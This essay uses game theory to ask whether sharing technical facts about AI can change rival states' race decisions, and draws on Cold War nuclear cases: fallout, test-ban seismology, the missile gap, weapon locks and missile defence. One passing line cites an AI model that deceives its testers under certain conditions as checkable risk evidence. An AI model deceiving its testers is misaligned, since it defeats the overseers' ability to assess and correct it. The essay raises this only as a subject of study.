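# Whether Sharing Technical Information About AI Changes Rival States' Strategic Calculations

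## How a fact can change a decision when aims stay the same

Governments that compete over a dangerous technology sometimes tell each other technical facts about it. American and Soviet officials and scientists did this with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. American and Chinese experts have done it with artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and their governments have also held official talks on AI. The facts may concern what a system can do, how it fails, or how its owner tests it. It is unclear whether hearing them makes any difference, since leaders who want to win usually still want to afterward.

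Decision theorists distinguish a leadership's preferences from its beliefs, and its choice depends on both. Its preferences are its ranking of outcomes, for instance winning alone above a truce, and a truce above losing. Its beliefs are its estimates of what will happen if it acts one way or another. A driver who badly wants to arrive first will turn off the road on hearing that the bridge ahead is down, even though her aim hasn't changed. A sceptic would say that sharing technical information makes no difference, because states race over clashing interests and a fact about software doesn't change those interests. But the fact can still change what a state expects to happen if it races, and so change its decision.

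A strategic calculation is the reasoning that leads from aims and beliefs to a choice. It can change even when two rivals' preferences stay as far apart as ever. Washington and Beijing can each reach a different decision without admiring the other's political system or agreeing on who should lead in AI. Each only has to revise an estimate enough that a different option looks best.

Technical information consists of facts about how a technology works, performs or fails, or how an outsider can check it, as distinct from statements of intention. Capability information covers what a state's systems can do or how far its programme has got. Risk information covers a technology's dangers to its owner and others, including accidents and loss of control. A safety method is a technique for making a system less dangerous or for testing whether it is dangerous. These categories overlap. A test showing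 that a model can help someone build a biological weapon reveals both a capability and a danger, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies such tests as an area where cooperation on safety could leak sensitive security information.

### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race for a very powerful AI system or hold back. Each values its own safe win at 1, both holding back at 0.6, a safe win by the rival at 0.2, and a disaster, which hits both of them, at −1. If either races, disaster follows with probability p. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

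If a state races while its rival holds back, it gets 1 for a safe win with probability 1 − p and −1 for a disaster with probability p, so racing is worth 1 − 2p. If both race and no disaster follows, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.2, an average of 0.6. The risk of disaster lowers this to 0.6 − 1.6p. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.2 if the rival wins safely and −1 if there is a disaster, so holding back is worth 0.2 − 1.2p.

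| Risk of disaster | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 5% | Hold back | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 30% | Race | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0.60 | −0.16 |

At 5%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.52 each, although they would have got 0.60 each by both holding back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, a state does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0.60 against 0.40) and to race if its rival races (0.12 against −0.16). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they trap a stag together. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the story to explain that states with a shared interest may still fail to act on it because a policy that pays when others cooperate can bring disaster when they do not.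 Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is already a stag hunt.

The switch comes at p = 20%, where 1 − 2p equals 0.6. The states' preferences are the same in the upper and lower halves of the table. Each state still ranks its own sole win first and disaster last.

The threshold also means that a fact can change a belief substantially without changing a decision. A leadership that triples its estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% still races (0.70 against 0.60). An estimate of 15% is not extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) takes that figure from expert surveys as the risk of catastrophe in a fuller model, where states also switch from racing to pausing at a threshold.

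Now suppose one state's scientists find that p is 30%, while the rival still believes it is 5%. The rival races, because at 5% racing is best whatever it expects the other state to do. If the informed state understands this, it races too, because racing is worth 0.12 to it and holding back while the rival races is worth −0.16. The new knowledge makes the informed state more worried but doesn't change what either state does. It does give the informed state a motive to share what it knows, since mutual restraint is worth 0.60 to it, compared with 0.12 for a race.

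Sharing the finding may not be enough either. Suppose both sides put the risk at 30%, and let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 0.60q − 0.16(1 − q) and racing is worth 0.40q + 0.12(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 0.28/0.48, so a state should hold back only if it is at least about 58% confident that its rival will. For any risk p above 20%, the required confidence is (1 − p)/4p, which falls as the risk rises, to 37.5% at a risk of 40% and 25% at a risk of 50%.

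Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) derive the general form of this result in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. In their game, each player chooses a peaceful or a hostile action, and each fears that the other is a "bad" type who will be hostile regardless. Mutual peace is worth 1 and mutual hostility 0, g is the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, and l is the loss from staying peaceful under attack. Peace is possible only if each side's estimated probability that the other is bad is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). Rescaled in this way, the race at 30% risk has g and l both at about 0.58 and a cutoff of about 42% mistrust, which is the same threshold expressed as mistrust instead of trust. Trust on one side is not enough. If everyone knows that the first player is harmless, but the first player thinks the second probably is not, the first turns hostile out of fear and the second,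 foreseeing this, does the same. Even when mistrust is low on both sides, mutual hostility remains a possible outcome, because each will attack if it expects an attack.

Information about risk and assurance about a rival's conduct therefore cannot replace each other. At a 5% risk, being certain that the rival will hold back only makes racing more attractive (0.90 against 0.60). At a 30% risk, two states that fully agree about the danger will still race if each doubts that the other will hold back.

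Safety methods fit this pattern less well, because sharing one can leave both states better or worse off. Suppose the two states share a technique that cuts the risk posed by a race from 30% to 5%. If they were already racing, each state's payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.52. If they were holding back, the technique removes their reason to do so, and each state's payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Information about capabilities instead changes a state's estimate of its odds of winning. At 30% risk, a state that learns it would win a two-sided race three times in four should hold back only if it is at least about 68% confident that its rival will too. A state that would win only one time in four needs about 41% confidence.

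All these numbers are illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that the argument from their own payoff table rests on the order of the outcomes and that the particular figures deserve little weight. The same is true of this table. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a leadership thinks disaster would be. If it thinks disaster no worse than a rival's victory (0.2 in place of −1), it switches only when the risk reaches 50%, so a finding of 30% that stops one government would not stop another.

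*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an extreme case of this, a formula in which a state's security is its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so any state that slows down for safety while its rival continues is worse off, and no warning could persuade it otherwise. If real leaderships think like that, the sceptic is right about risk information, but the formula cannot establish whether any particular government does.

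### Why a warning is hard to believe

The account so far leaves out how the states learn about the risk. In practice, one of them has to hear about it from the other, and it needs a reason to believe what it hears. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener can't check it.

Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a post that did not suit her ability. She tells the employer the truth about her ability, and the employer can believe her, because a bad match would hurt them both. If one post paid so much better that she wanted it whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from the same statement. Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it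 is true.

In the worked example, a warning about AI risk is not credible. Suppose a state knows that the true risk is 5%. If it convinces its rival that the risk is 30% and that it will hold back itself, the rival holds back and the deceiver races for a payoff of 0.90, compared with 0.52 if it had been honest and both had raced. If the true risk is 30%, the state also wants its rival to believe 30%. It would give the same warning either way, so a suspicious rival learns nothing from it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general rule that no message is informative in equilibrium when the speaker always wants the same response.

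This is the extreme case, and a milder one may be more realistic. Farrell and Rabin describe a result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little can still convey some information if the message is imprecise. A government might be believed if it calls a danger serious, but not if it gives a percentage.

Promises have a similar problem. At 30% risk, a state that promises "we will hold back if you do" has good reason to keep its word if it expects its rival to believe it. But a state that planned to race would make the same promise, since it gets 0.40 if its rival holds back and only 0.12 if its rival races. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from cases like this that such talk achieves nothing. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but still suspect that talk would do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt the stag.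 At 5% risk, talk would not help even in this way, because neither side would want to keep its promise.

Hard evidence is information that the receiver can check, reproduce or observe for itself. Risk information is easier to prove in this way than capability information, which is hard to prove without revealing secrets. If a type of AI model deceives its testers under certain conditions, the rival's engineers can try the same test on their own models and need not trust the people who told them about it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One is that states have private information about their military strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it for a better bargain. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state may expect its rival to break the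 bargain once doing so benefits the rival. The race at 5% risk is a commitment problem because both sides know all the facts and each would still defect from an agreement to hold back.

For assurance about conduct, hard evidence means being able to see what the rival does. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a version of their game in which one player moves first and the other responds to what it sees. When this version is applied to the race at 30% risk, a state that visibly holds back first needs to be only about 37% confident that its rival will hold back too, compared with 58% when neither can see the other's choice before making its own. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival will mistake restraint for racing, and race in reply, the figure rises to about 41%. This is the basic case for verification, the procedures by which one state checks that another is doing what it says.

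States also worry about what the winner would do with its victory, which they cannot learn by observing the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage from AI and that alone knows whether it would use the advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. In the worked example, the 0.2 that each state assigns to a safe win by the other reflects this uncertainty. Credible reassurance about the winner's intentions would raise the 0.2 and make holding back less risky, even with no new fact about the technology.

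### Who hears the fact

In the example, the decision-maker's estimate is the one that matters. A state whose scientists estimate 30% but whose leaders estimate 5% behaves like the uninformed state. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which treats a nation as a single rational actor even though its governing party may be trying to win the next election instead.

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments. In track 1.5, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside private experts, and in track two, private experts meet without officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy as an example of track 1.5. The dialogue ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and officers, as well as think-tank researchers.

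According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), unofficial, or track-two, talks let people go beyond their governments' talking points and try out ideas in private, and they can continue when official talks break down. They work best with some connection to formal policymaking. USIP uses the term "transfer mechanisms" for the ways ideas from these talks reach officials, such as confidential briefings, memos, speeches and newspaper articles. Getting a technical fact to officials is often the hard part. For example, a Chinese or American researcher may be persuaded of a fact at a track-two meeting, then write a memo about it that no senior official reads.

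The tracks also suit different kinds of message. An independent scientist can explain a failure mode as well as any minister, and perhaps more believably, but she cannot promise that her government will hold back. Unofficial talks should therefore be better at conveying risk information than at giving assurance about conduct, though officials in a track 1.5 meeting may hint at their government's intentions.

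### How to tell whether a calculation changed

The example specifies what each state believes, but historians can readily see only what states chose, and a choice can change for reasons unrelated to a disclosed fact. Any claim that a disclosure mattered has to begin with what one side disclosed, who received it and what they did next.

Records of internal deliberation are the best evidence of why a state changed its decision. Minutes, memoranda or intelligence assessments may show an official citing the disclosed fact as a reason, ideally in an argument with colleagues who wanted to continue. Memoirs are weaker evidence because the writers know the outcome and often want to protect their reputations. The archives on recent AI decisions are mostly closed, so researchers have to rely more on other evidence.

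Timing can rule out an explanation more easily than it can establish one. If a government had already decided to cancel a programme, what its rival said the following month did not cause that decision. If a government changes course soon after a disclosure, the disclosure may have influenced it, but a budget, election or accident around the same time could also explain the change.

Sacrifices help show whether a government believes what it says or is only being polite. Signing a joint statement about the dangers of AI commits it to very little, but delaying a deployment, giving up a weapon or admitting inspectors means losing something it would rather keep. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that such gestures can also reassure the other side if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. The most informative concession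 is therefore one that a state intent on exploiting its rival would have refused.

Competing explanations need to be considered in every case. The programme may have been too expensive, or may not have worked. The receiving state's own scientists may have already reached the same finding. A new leader may have taken over with different aims, in which case the disclosure may have had little to do with the decision.

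A state's decision to keep racing after a disclosure also needs careful interpretation. The state may not have believed the disclosure. It may have believed it but raised its estimate of the danger too little to change course. Or it may have raised its estimate enough but doubted that its rival would hold back. Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart without internal records.

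## Early nuclear disclosures to the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1963

Spies gave Moscow its first detailed facts about American nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, writes in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994) that the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, and its head of weapons design, Yulii Khariton, based the first Soviet bomb on this description. Stalin had already decided he wanted a bomb, so the stolen design did not affect that decision, but it did affect how his scientists built the bomb and probably how soon they finished.

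Between 1954 and 1962 Soviet leaders also learned about how far fallout spreads, how well instruments can detect a secret test, which side had more missiles, and how to lock a nuclear weapon. Americans either told them these things openly or could not hide them. In each case, the Soviet reaction is hard to document. Holloway warns that participants' memoirs are selective, vague about dates and marked by censorship, and that the most important archives were still closed when he wrote.

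### The Bravo test and Malenkov's speech

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Press reports collected in *Experiment in Annihilation* put the expected force at four to six megatons and the actual force at about fourteen, close to historians' current figure of fifteen. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The United States had not meant to tell the Soviet Union anything, but President Eisenhower admitted that the result had surprised the scientists, and foreign laboratories could analyse the ash themselves.

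On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that a third world war would mean "the destruction of world civilization". TIME's *The Cold War* pointed out that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that a new war would destroy only capitalism.

Soviet physicists were alarmed too. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes an article that Kurchatov and several colleagues drafted that spring. They calculated that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable. On 1 April, the minister in charge of the weapons programme sent the draft to Malenkov, to the party leader Nikita Khrushchev and to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The government never published it.

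Bravo is a more likely influence on the physicists' draft than on Malenkov's speech. Malenkov spoke almost three weeks before the draft went out, so the draft cannot have prompted the speech. He also spoke two days before the fishing boat reached harbour and twelve days before Eisenhower's admission, so he can have known little about what had gone wrong at Bravo. He may have heard the physicists' views in private, since they had tested a hydrogen bomb of their own in August 1953. American news about an earlier test may also have reached him.

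Malenkov soon took his statement back. In late April he returned to the old doctrine, telling the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, that a new war would bring the collapse of capitalism. At a Central Committee meeting in January 1955, Khrushchev and Molotov attacked the original statement as an error that would discourage communists, and Malenkov lost the premiership the following month. The speech was only one of his colleagues' complaints, along with his economic policy and his past alliance with Stalin's police chief, Lavrenti Beria.

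Historians disagree about how much of this dispute was about nuclear war and how much was about power. Khrushchev's later conduct suggests that he accepted much of what he had condemned. In 1956 he announced that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable. He also told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons, in 1953, he could not sleep for days, until he convinced himself that nobody would ever be able to use them. That account is a recollection from long afterwards, and Soviet officials, not Americans, gave the briefing. Still, it is consistent with the view that several Soviet leaders privately believed the danger and saw that saying so would hurt them politically.

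None of this slowed the Soviet weapons programme, which tested a much more powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1955. A leader could believe that a nuclear war would end civilisation and still want more bombs to deter the other side from starting one.

### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

Fear of fallout led to a campaign against nuclear testing. Washington wanted a working control system before any ban because it thought a closed society could test in secret, while Moscow wanted the ban first and suspected inspectors of being spies. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet to work out what a control system could detect. Khrushchev at first refused, saying a ban was a political matter, but agreed in May.

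The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Herbert Scoville of the CIA, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called it in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, since the East European delegates only presented papers. The experts quickly agreed that radioactive debris and sound waves would reveal most tests in the air or at sea. Tests deep underground were harder to detect, and the experts had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

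Their method depended on the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to arrive. An underground explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground away in some directions and draws it back in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any one station means the event was an earthquake. If the first movement is upward at every station, the event may be an explosion, or an earthquake whose downward signals were too faint to read or went where there was no station.

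The number of stations mattered so much because more stations, on more sides of the event, give a better chance of catching a downward signal, and weak events need closer stations. Who ran them also mattered. Western experts pointed out that switching a few wires would make an upward movement record as a downward one, and so make a bomb look like an earthquake.

Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe three designs that the delegates considered.

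| Design | Network | Claimed performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 control posts | Existing earthquake stations would suffice |
| American study | About 650 stations | Identifies 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships | Identifies 90% of events of 5 kilotons or more |

The conference recommended a system based on the British design. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180 posts, which matches the number of land posts and ships combined. The network could not identify the remaining 10% of events, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 a year (American). Inspectors would have to visit those sites, but the delegates did not settle who would decide when. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet side wanted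 a veto.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed treaty talks and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. Khrushchev accepted the proposed start date. After a last rush of tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years.

The agreed physics probably helped bring this about. Eisenhower already leaned towards a ban, and he could now answer officials who said nobody could police one. But both sides had other reasons. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, right after a large series of tests, and was gaining a propaganda advantage from it. In April, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had concluded that further testing by both sides would erode the American lead, which made a ban attractive even to Americans who did not trust Moscow.

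### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the treaty talks opened, the United States held a test series called Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart that the tests had shown signals from underground explosions to be weaker than the experts had assumed. The Geneva system would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than 5, unless the two sides added many more stations.

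Soviet negotiators refused for months to consider the data. Their scientists met the Americans in late 1959, but the discussion went badly. The Soviet experts argued that the American seismographs were not the model the conference had specified. Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that no Soviet scientist defended the American instrument and no American criticised it.

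The two sides also drew different lines through the same measurements. With Y for an explosion's yield in kilotons and M for its seismic magnitude, the formulas that Barth reports are:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A 1-kiloton explosion has a log Y of zero, so the Americans gave it a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this gap greatly changed the estimate of how many earthquakes a year would resemble such an explosion. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. The Americans now estimated 25,000 and the Soviet team 3,000. For a 19-kiloton explosion, the size of the largest Hardtack shot that gave good seismic data, the formulas differ by only about 0.1. The two sides were therefore disagreeing about small explosions, for which the data were poorest.

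Part of the disagreement was scientific. Seismic signals are faint in a shadow zone between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the earth bends the waves away. The Soviet seismologists left out readings from this zone because they thought them unreliable. The Americans thought it improper to drop measurements that gave an unwelcome answer. Later work at the Nevada site put the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion at 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the values from the two sides' formulas. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, the figure was 4.45, higher than either side had claimed.

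Soviet scientists could check the data only in part. They could redo the calculations, but they could not repeat the explosions, because their country had not yet held an underground nuclear test. The Americans faced the same difficulty in March 1960, when the Soviet Union reported that 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would in Nevada. If true, this meant that tests on Soviet territory would be easier to detect than Americans feared. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, refused to accept the claim because the Soviet side had supplied no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales consider the comparison about right.

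Latter was also chiefly responsible for a theory that did more damage to the talks. A bomb exploded in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one.

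Bethe and Latter presented the theory together in 1959. This should have made it more believable, since Bethe wanted a test ban and Latter opposed one. But the Soviet delegates were outraged and asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. Accounts differ on whether they eventually accepted the theory. Richards and Zavales report that they accepted it as valid on paper but denied that anyone could make it work, while Barth reports that they rejected it as speculation.

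They had some reason to doubt its practical importance. Small chemical explosions in cavities supported the principle but gave a factor below 300. An American project to dig a cavity for a 100-ton nuclear test was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had cost more than that and digging of the cavity had not started, even though the work did not have to be kept secret.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

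The American data first changed the United States' own position. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the sea and the lower atmosphere, which both sides could detect. Khrushchev refused. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests as well, but only those above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it estimated to be equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this limit in March on condition that both countries and Britain also stopped smaller tests while scientists improved detection.

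The two sides' stated positions were now close except on inspections. Washington wanted about twenty a year on Soviet territory, and in 1961 Moscow offered three. That September the Soviet Union began testing again with a very large series that it had evidently been preparing for some time, and the United States resumed two weeks later.

Better seismology then narrowed the technical gap. The United States had begun to spend heavily on detection research in 1959, and by 1962 its scientists had cut their estimate of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. They expected to be able to identify all but ten to fifteen of these. The United States dropped the magnitude limit and by the end of 1962 had reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year. Khrushchev would allow two or three. The remaining difference had little to do with seismology, because Khrushchev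 saw foreign inspectors as spies and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which would probably have rejected a treaty with so few inspections.

In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand that any partial ban also suspend underground tests. Within weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it required no inspections because each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement, and public anger about fallout gave them a reason to start with atmospheric tests. The treaty also restricted the weapons laboratories less than a full ban would have. The American military chiefs made a large underground test programme a condition of their support.

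Historians differ on how much the science mattered. Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a full ban, and they show that this belief was badly wrong. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell from a 5-kiloton explosion. The true figure was about zero. Barth puts more weight on politics and argues that the scientists' disagreement reflected their governments' disagreement.

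Later events support Barth. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had asked of them in 1963, but governments did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996. In the meantime they carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, and American and Soviet scientists were still arguing for better monitoring in the 1980s. Opponents of a ban had a respectable argument in 1959 because the estimates were bad, but they were not won over when those estimates were corrected.

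### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about his long-range missiles, and many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in building them. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Within weeks of taking office, his officials found that the United States was ahead. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* credits the first reconnaissance satellites with much of the improved intelligence.

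In a public speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. He later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that the speech was the culmination of several statements he and his colleagues had made to "get the word out" about American superiority.

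Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that Washington knew too. He was well placed to judge whether the Americans were guessing, since he could compare their claim with the truth. He could no longer expect them to give way in a crisis out of fear of missiles he did not have.

It is less clear how Khrushchev responded to Gilpatric's speech. Nine days after it, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever tested. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, and in the same address had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin. The speech therefore cannot have caused either decision, although earlier American statements might have contributed to the Berlin concession.

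The bigger claim is that the speech pushed Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba, a plan he took to his colleagues in May 1962. He needed years to build a large force of intercontinental missiles, but he had plenty of shorter-range ones that could reach much of the United States from Cuba. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that American displays of superiority, meant to deter Khrushchev, helped to provoke him. If they are right, this disclosure changed his strategic calculations and made the United States less safe.

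There are several other explanations. After the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, Khrushchev had good reason to expect another American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the decision above all to his belief that Kennedy was weak, based on the Bay of Pigs and their meeting in Vienna. This is hard to reconcile with the first explanation, in which Khrushchev felt cornered rather than confident of an easy win, though he may have felt both at different times.

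Khrushchev's own accounts do not settle why he put missiles in Cuba. In his memoirs he said that he wanted to protect Cuba, and added that the missiles would also have evened the balance of power. The Cold War International History Project (2024) has published a record of him explaining his motives to the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, on 30 October 1962. He gave this account much closer to the events, but he had just agreed to remove the missiles and had strong reason to present the affair to an ally as a success.

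It is hard to separate the effect of Gilpatric's speech from the effect of the weapons it described. By the middle of 1962 the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and was still building more. Khrushchev would have had to worry about that imbalance even without the speech. The speech may have made the problem more urgent by publicly ending his bluff, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

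### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s American nuclear weapons were kept at bases across Europe, some under the day-to-day control of allied forces. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make, in a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive, "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Engineers had developed a lock, the permissive action link, that stopped anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher command. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, both American and allied.

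The administration then talked openly about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them at an arms control symposium in Michigan, and an academic journal later printed his speech. By later accounts, officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. An unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans, so a lock on a Soviet missile would make both countries safer.

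In 1962, McNaughton disclosed the idea of a coded lock and the reasons for wanting one. The designs remained secret, and nothing in the public record of that year shows American officials handing over a device or a blueprint. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore overstates what happened that year when it says that the United States shared the "technology" with Moscow. The idea alone may have been enough for a competent weapons laboratory, since the hard part was recognizing that a government might want to guard against its own officers.

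The Soviet government already knew that it had to guard against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, special units held many of its warheads apart from the forces that would fire them. The warheads it sent to Cuba in 1962 had no locks comparable to the American ones, and Moscow relied on custody and orders to control them. Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) describes coded devices on later Soviet missiles that blocked a launch without authority from above. This sequence is equally consistent with American influence and with Soviet engineers solving a familiar problem once their missiles were ready to fire at short notice and separate storage was no longer practical. Without Soviet records of the decision, nobody can say how much the American example influenced it.

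A lock on nuclear weapons can also make a government more willing to keep them ready for use. RAND reports that American officials later refused to share the technology with Pakistan for this reason. The concern applied less to the Soviet Union, because Moscow was going to keep missiles on alert with or without American advice.

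## The argument over missile defence and the ABM Treaty, 1964 to 1972

In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster suggested that both countries give up building large defences against ballistic missiles, which he expected to cost at least $15 billion. The Soviet Union had already started building one around Moscow. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned all but very small defences. In the years between, American scientists and officials repeatedly explained to their Soviet counterparts why large defences would leave both countries worse off. Writers who think technical talks can change a rival's decisions cite this case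 more often than any other.

### Why a shield would bring more missiles

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. The American objection to it began with deterrence, the idea that neither side attacks because each knows the other could still destroy it in return. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. He said that 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its people and half its industry.

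To let fewer than 400 of the 2,200 warheads through, a Soviet defence would have to stop more than 1,800, or 82%. Suppose, for illustration, that each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, whether or not others miss. Two interceptors per warhead would let 550 warheads through and three would let 275 through, so the defence would need three per warhead, or 6,600 in all. If the United States then doubled its warheads to 4,400, three interceptors per warhead would let 550 through, so the defence would need four, or 17,600 in all. The Soviet Union would have to add 11,000 interceptors to counter 2,200 new warheads, or five for each.

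According to the cost-exchange argument, if stopping one warhead takes five interceptors, the defender can keep up only if those interceptors, with their share of the radars, cost less than the warhead. American engineers thought they cost more. Decoys also helped the attacker, since a light decoy costs little and uses up an interceptor if the radar can't tell it from a warhead. So did the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets, so the attacker could add a warhead without adding a missile.

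McNamara reasoned in the same way about an American shield. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, he wrote that the Soviet Union would have to answer it with more offensive weapons, and that the damage from a Soviet attack would then be about as bad as before. In San Francisco he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He put the price of a heavy American system at $40 billion and said he would gladly pay several times that for an impenetrable shield. Even the "thick" version of the American system would have covered only 25 or 50 cities, according to a State Department history.

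The argument has two weak points. It assumes the rival will respond, and it judges a defence by whether it prevents the destruction of a society. A leader who expected war anyway might want a defence that saved ten million people out of a hundred million. But the Soviet Union did have reason to expect a response. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) shows that American war plans began with heavy attacks on Soviet missile defences.

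### The scientists who carried the argument

A Soviet audience first heard the argument for banning missile defences at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made that argument in 1964, the year of the Pugwash meeting at Udaipur in India. That June, a smaller group of Americans and Soviets, usually called the Soviet–American Disarmament Study, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chairing the American side. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, the Ford Foundation paid for the project and the June agenda included anti-missile systems.

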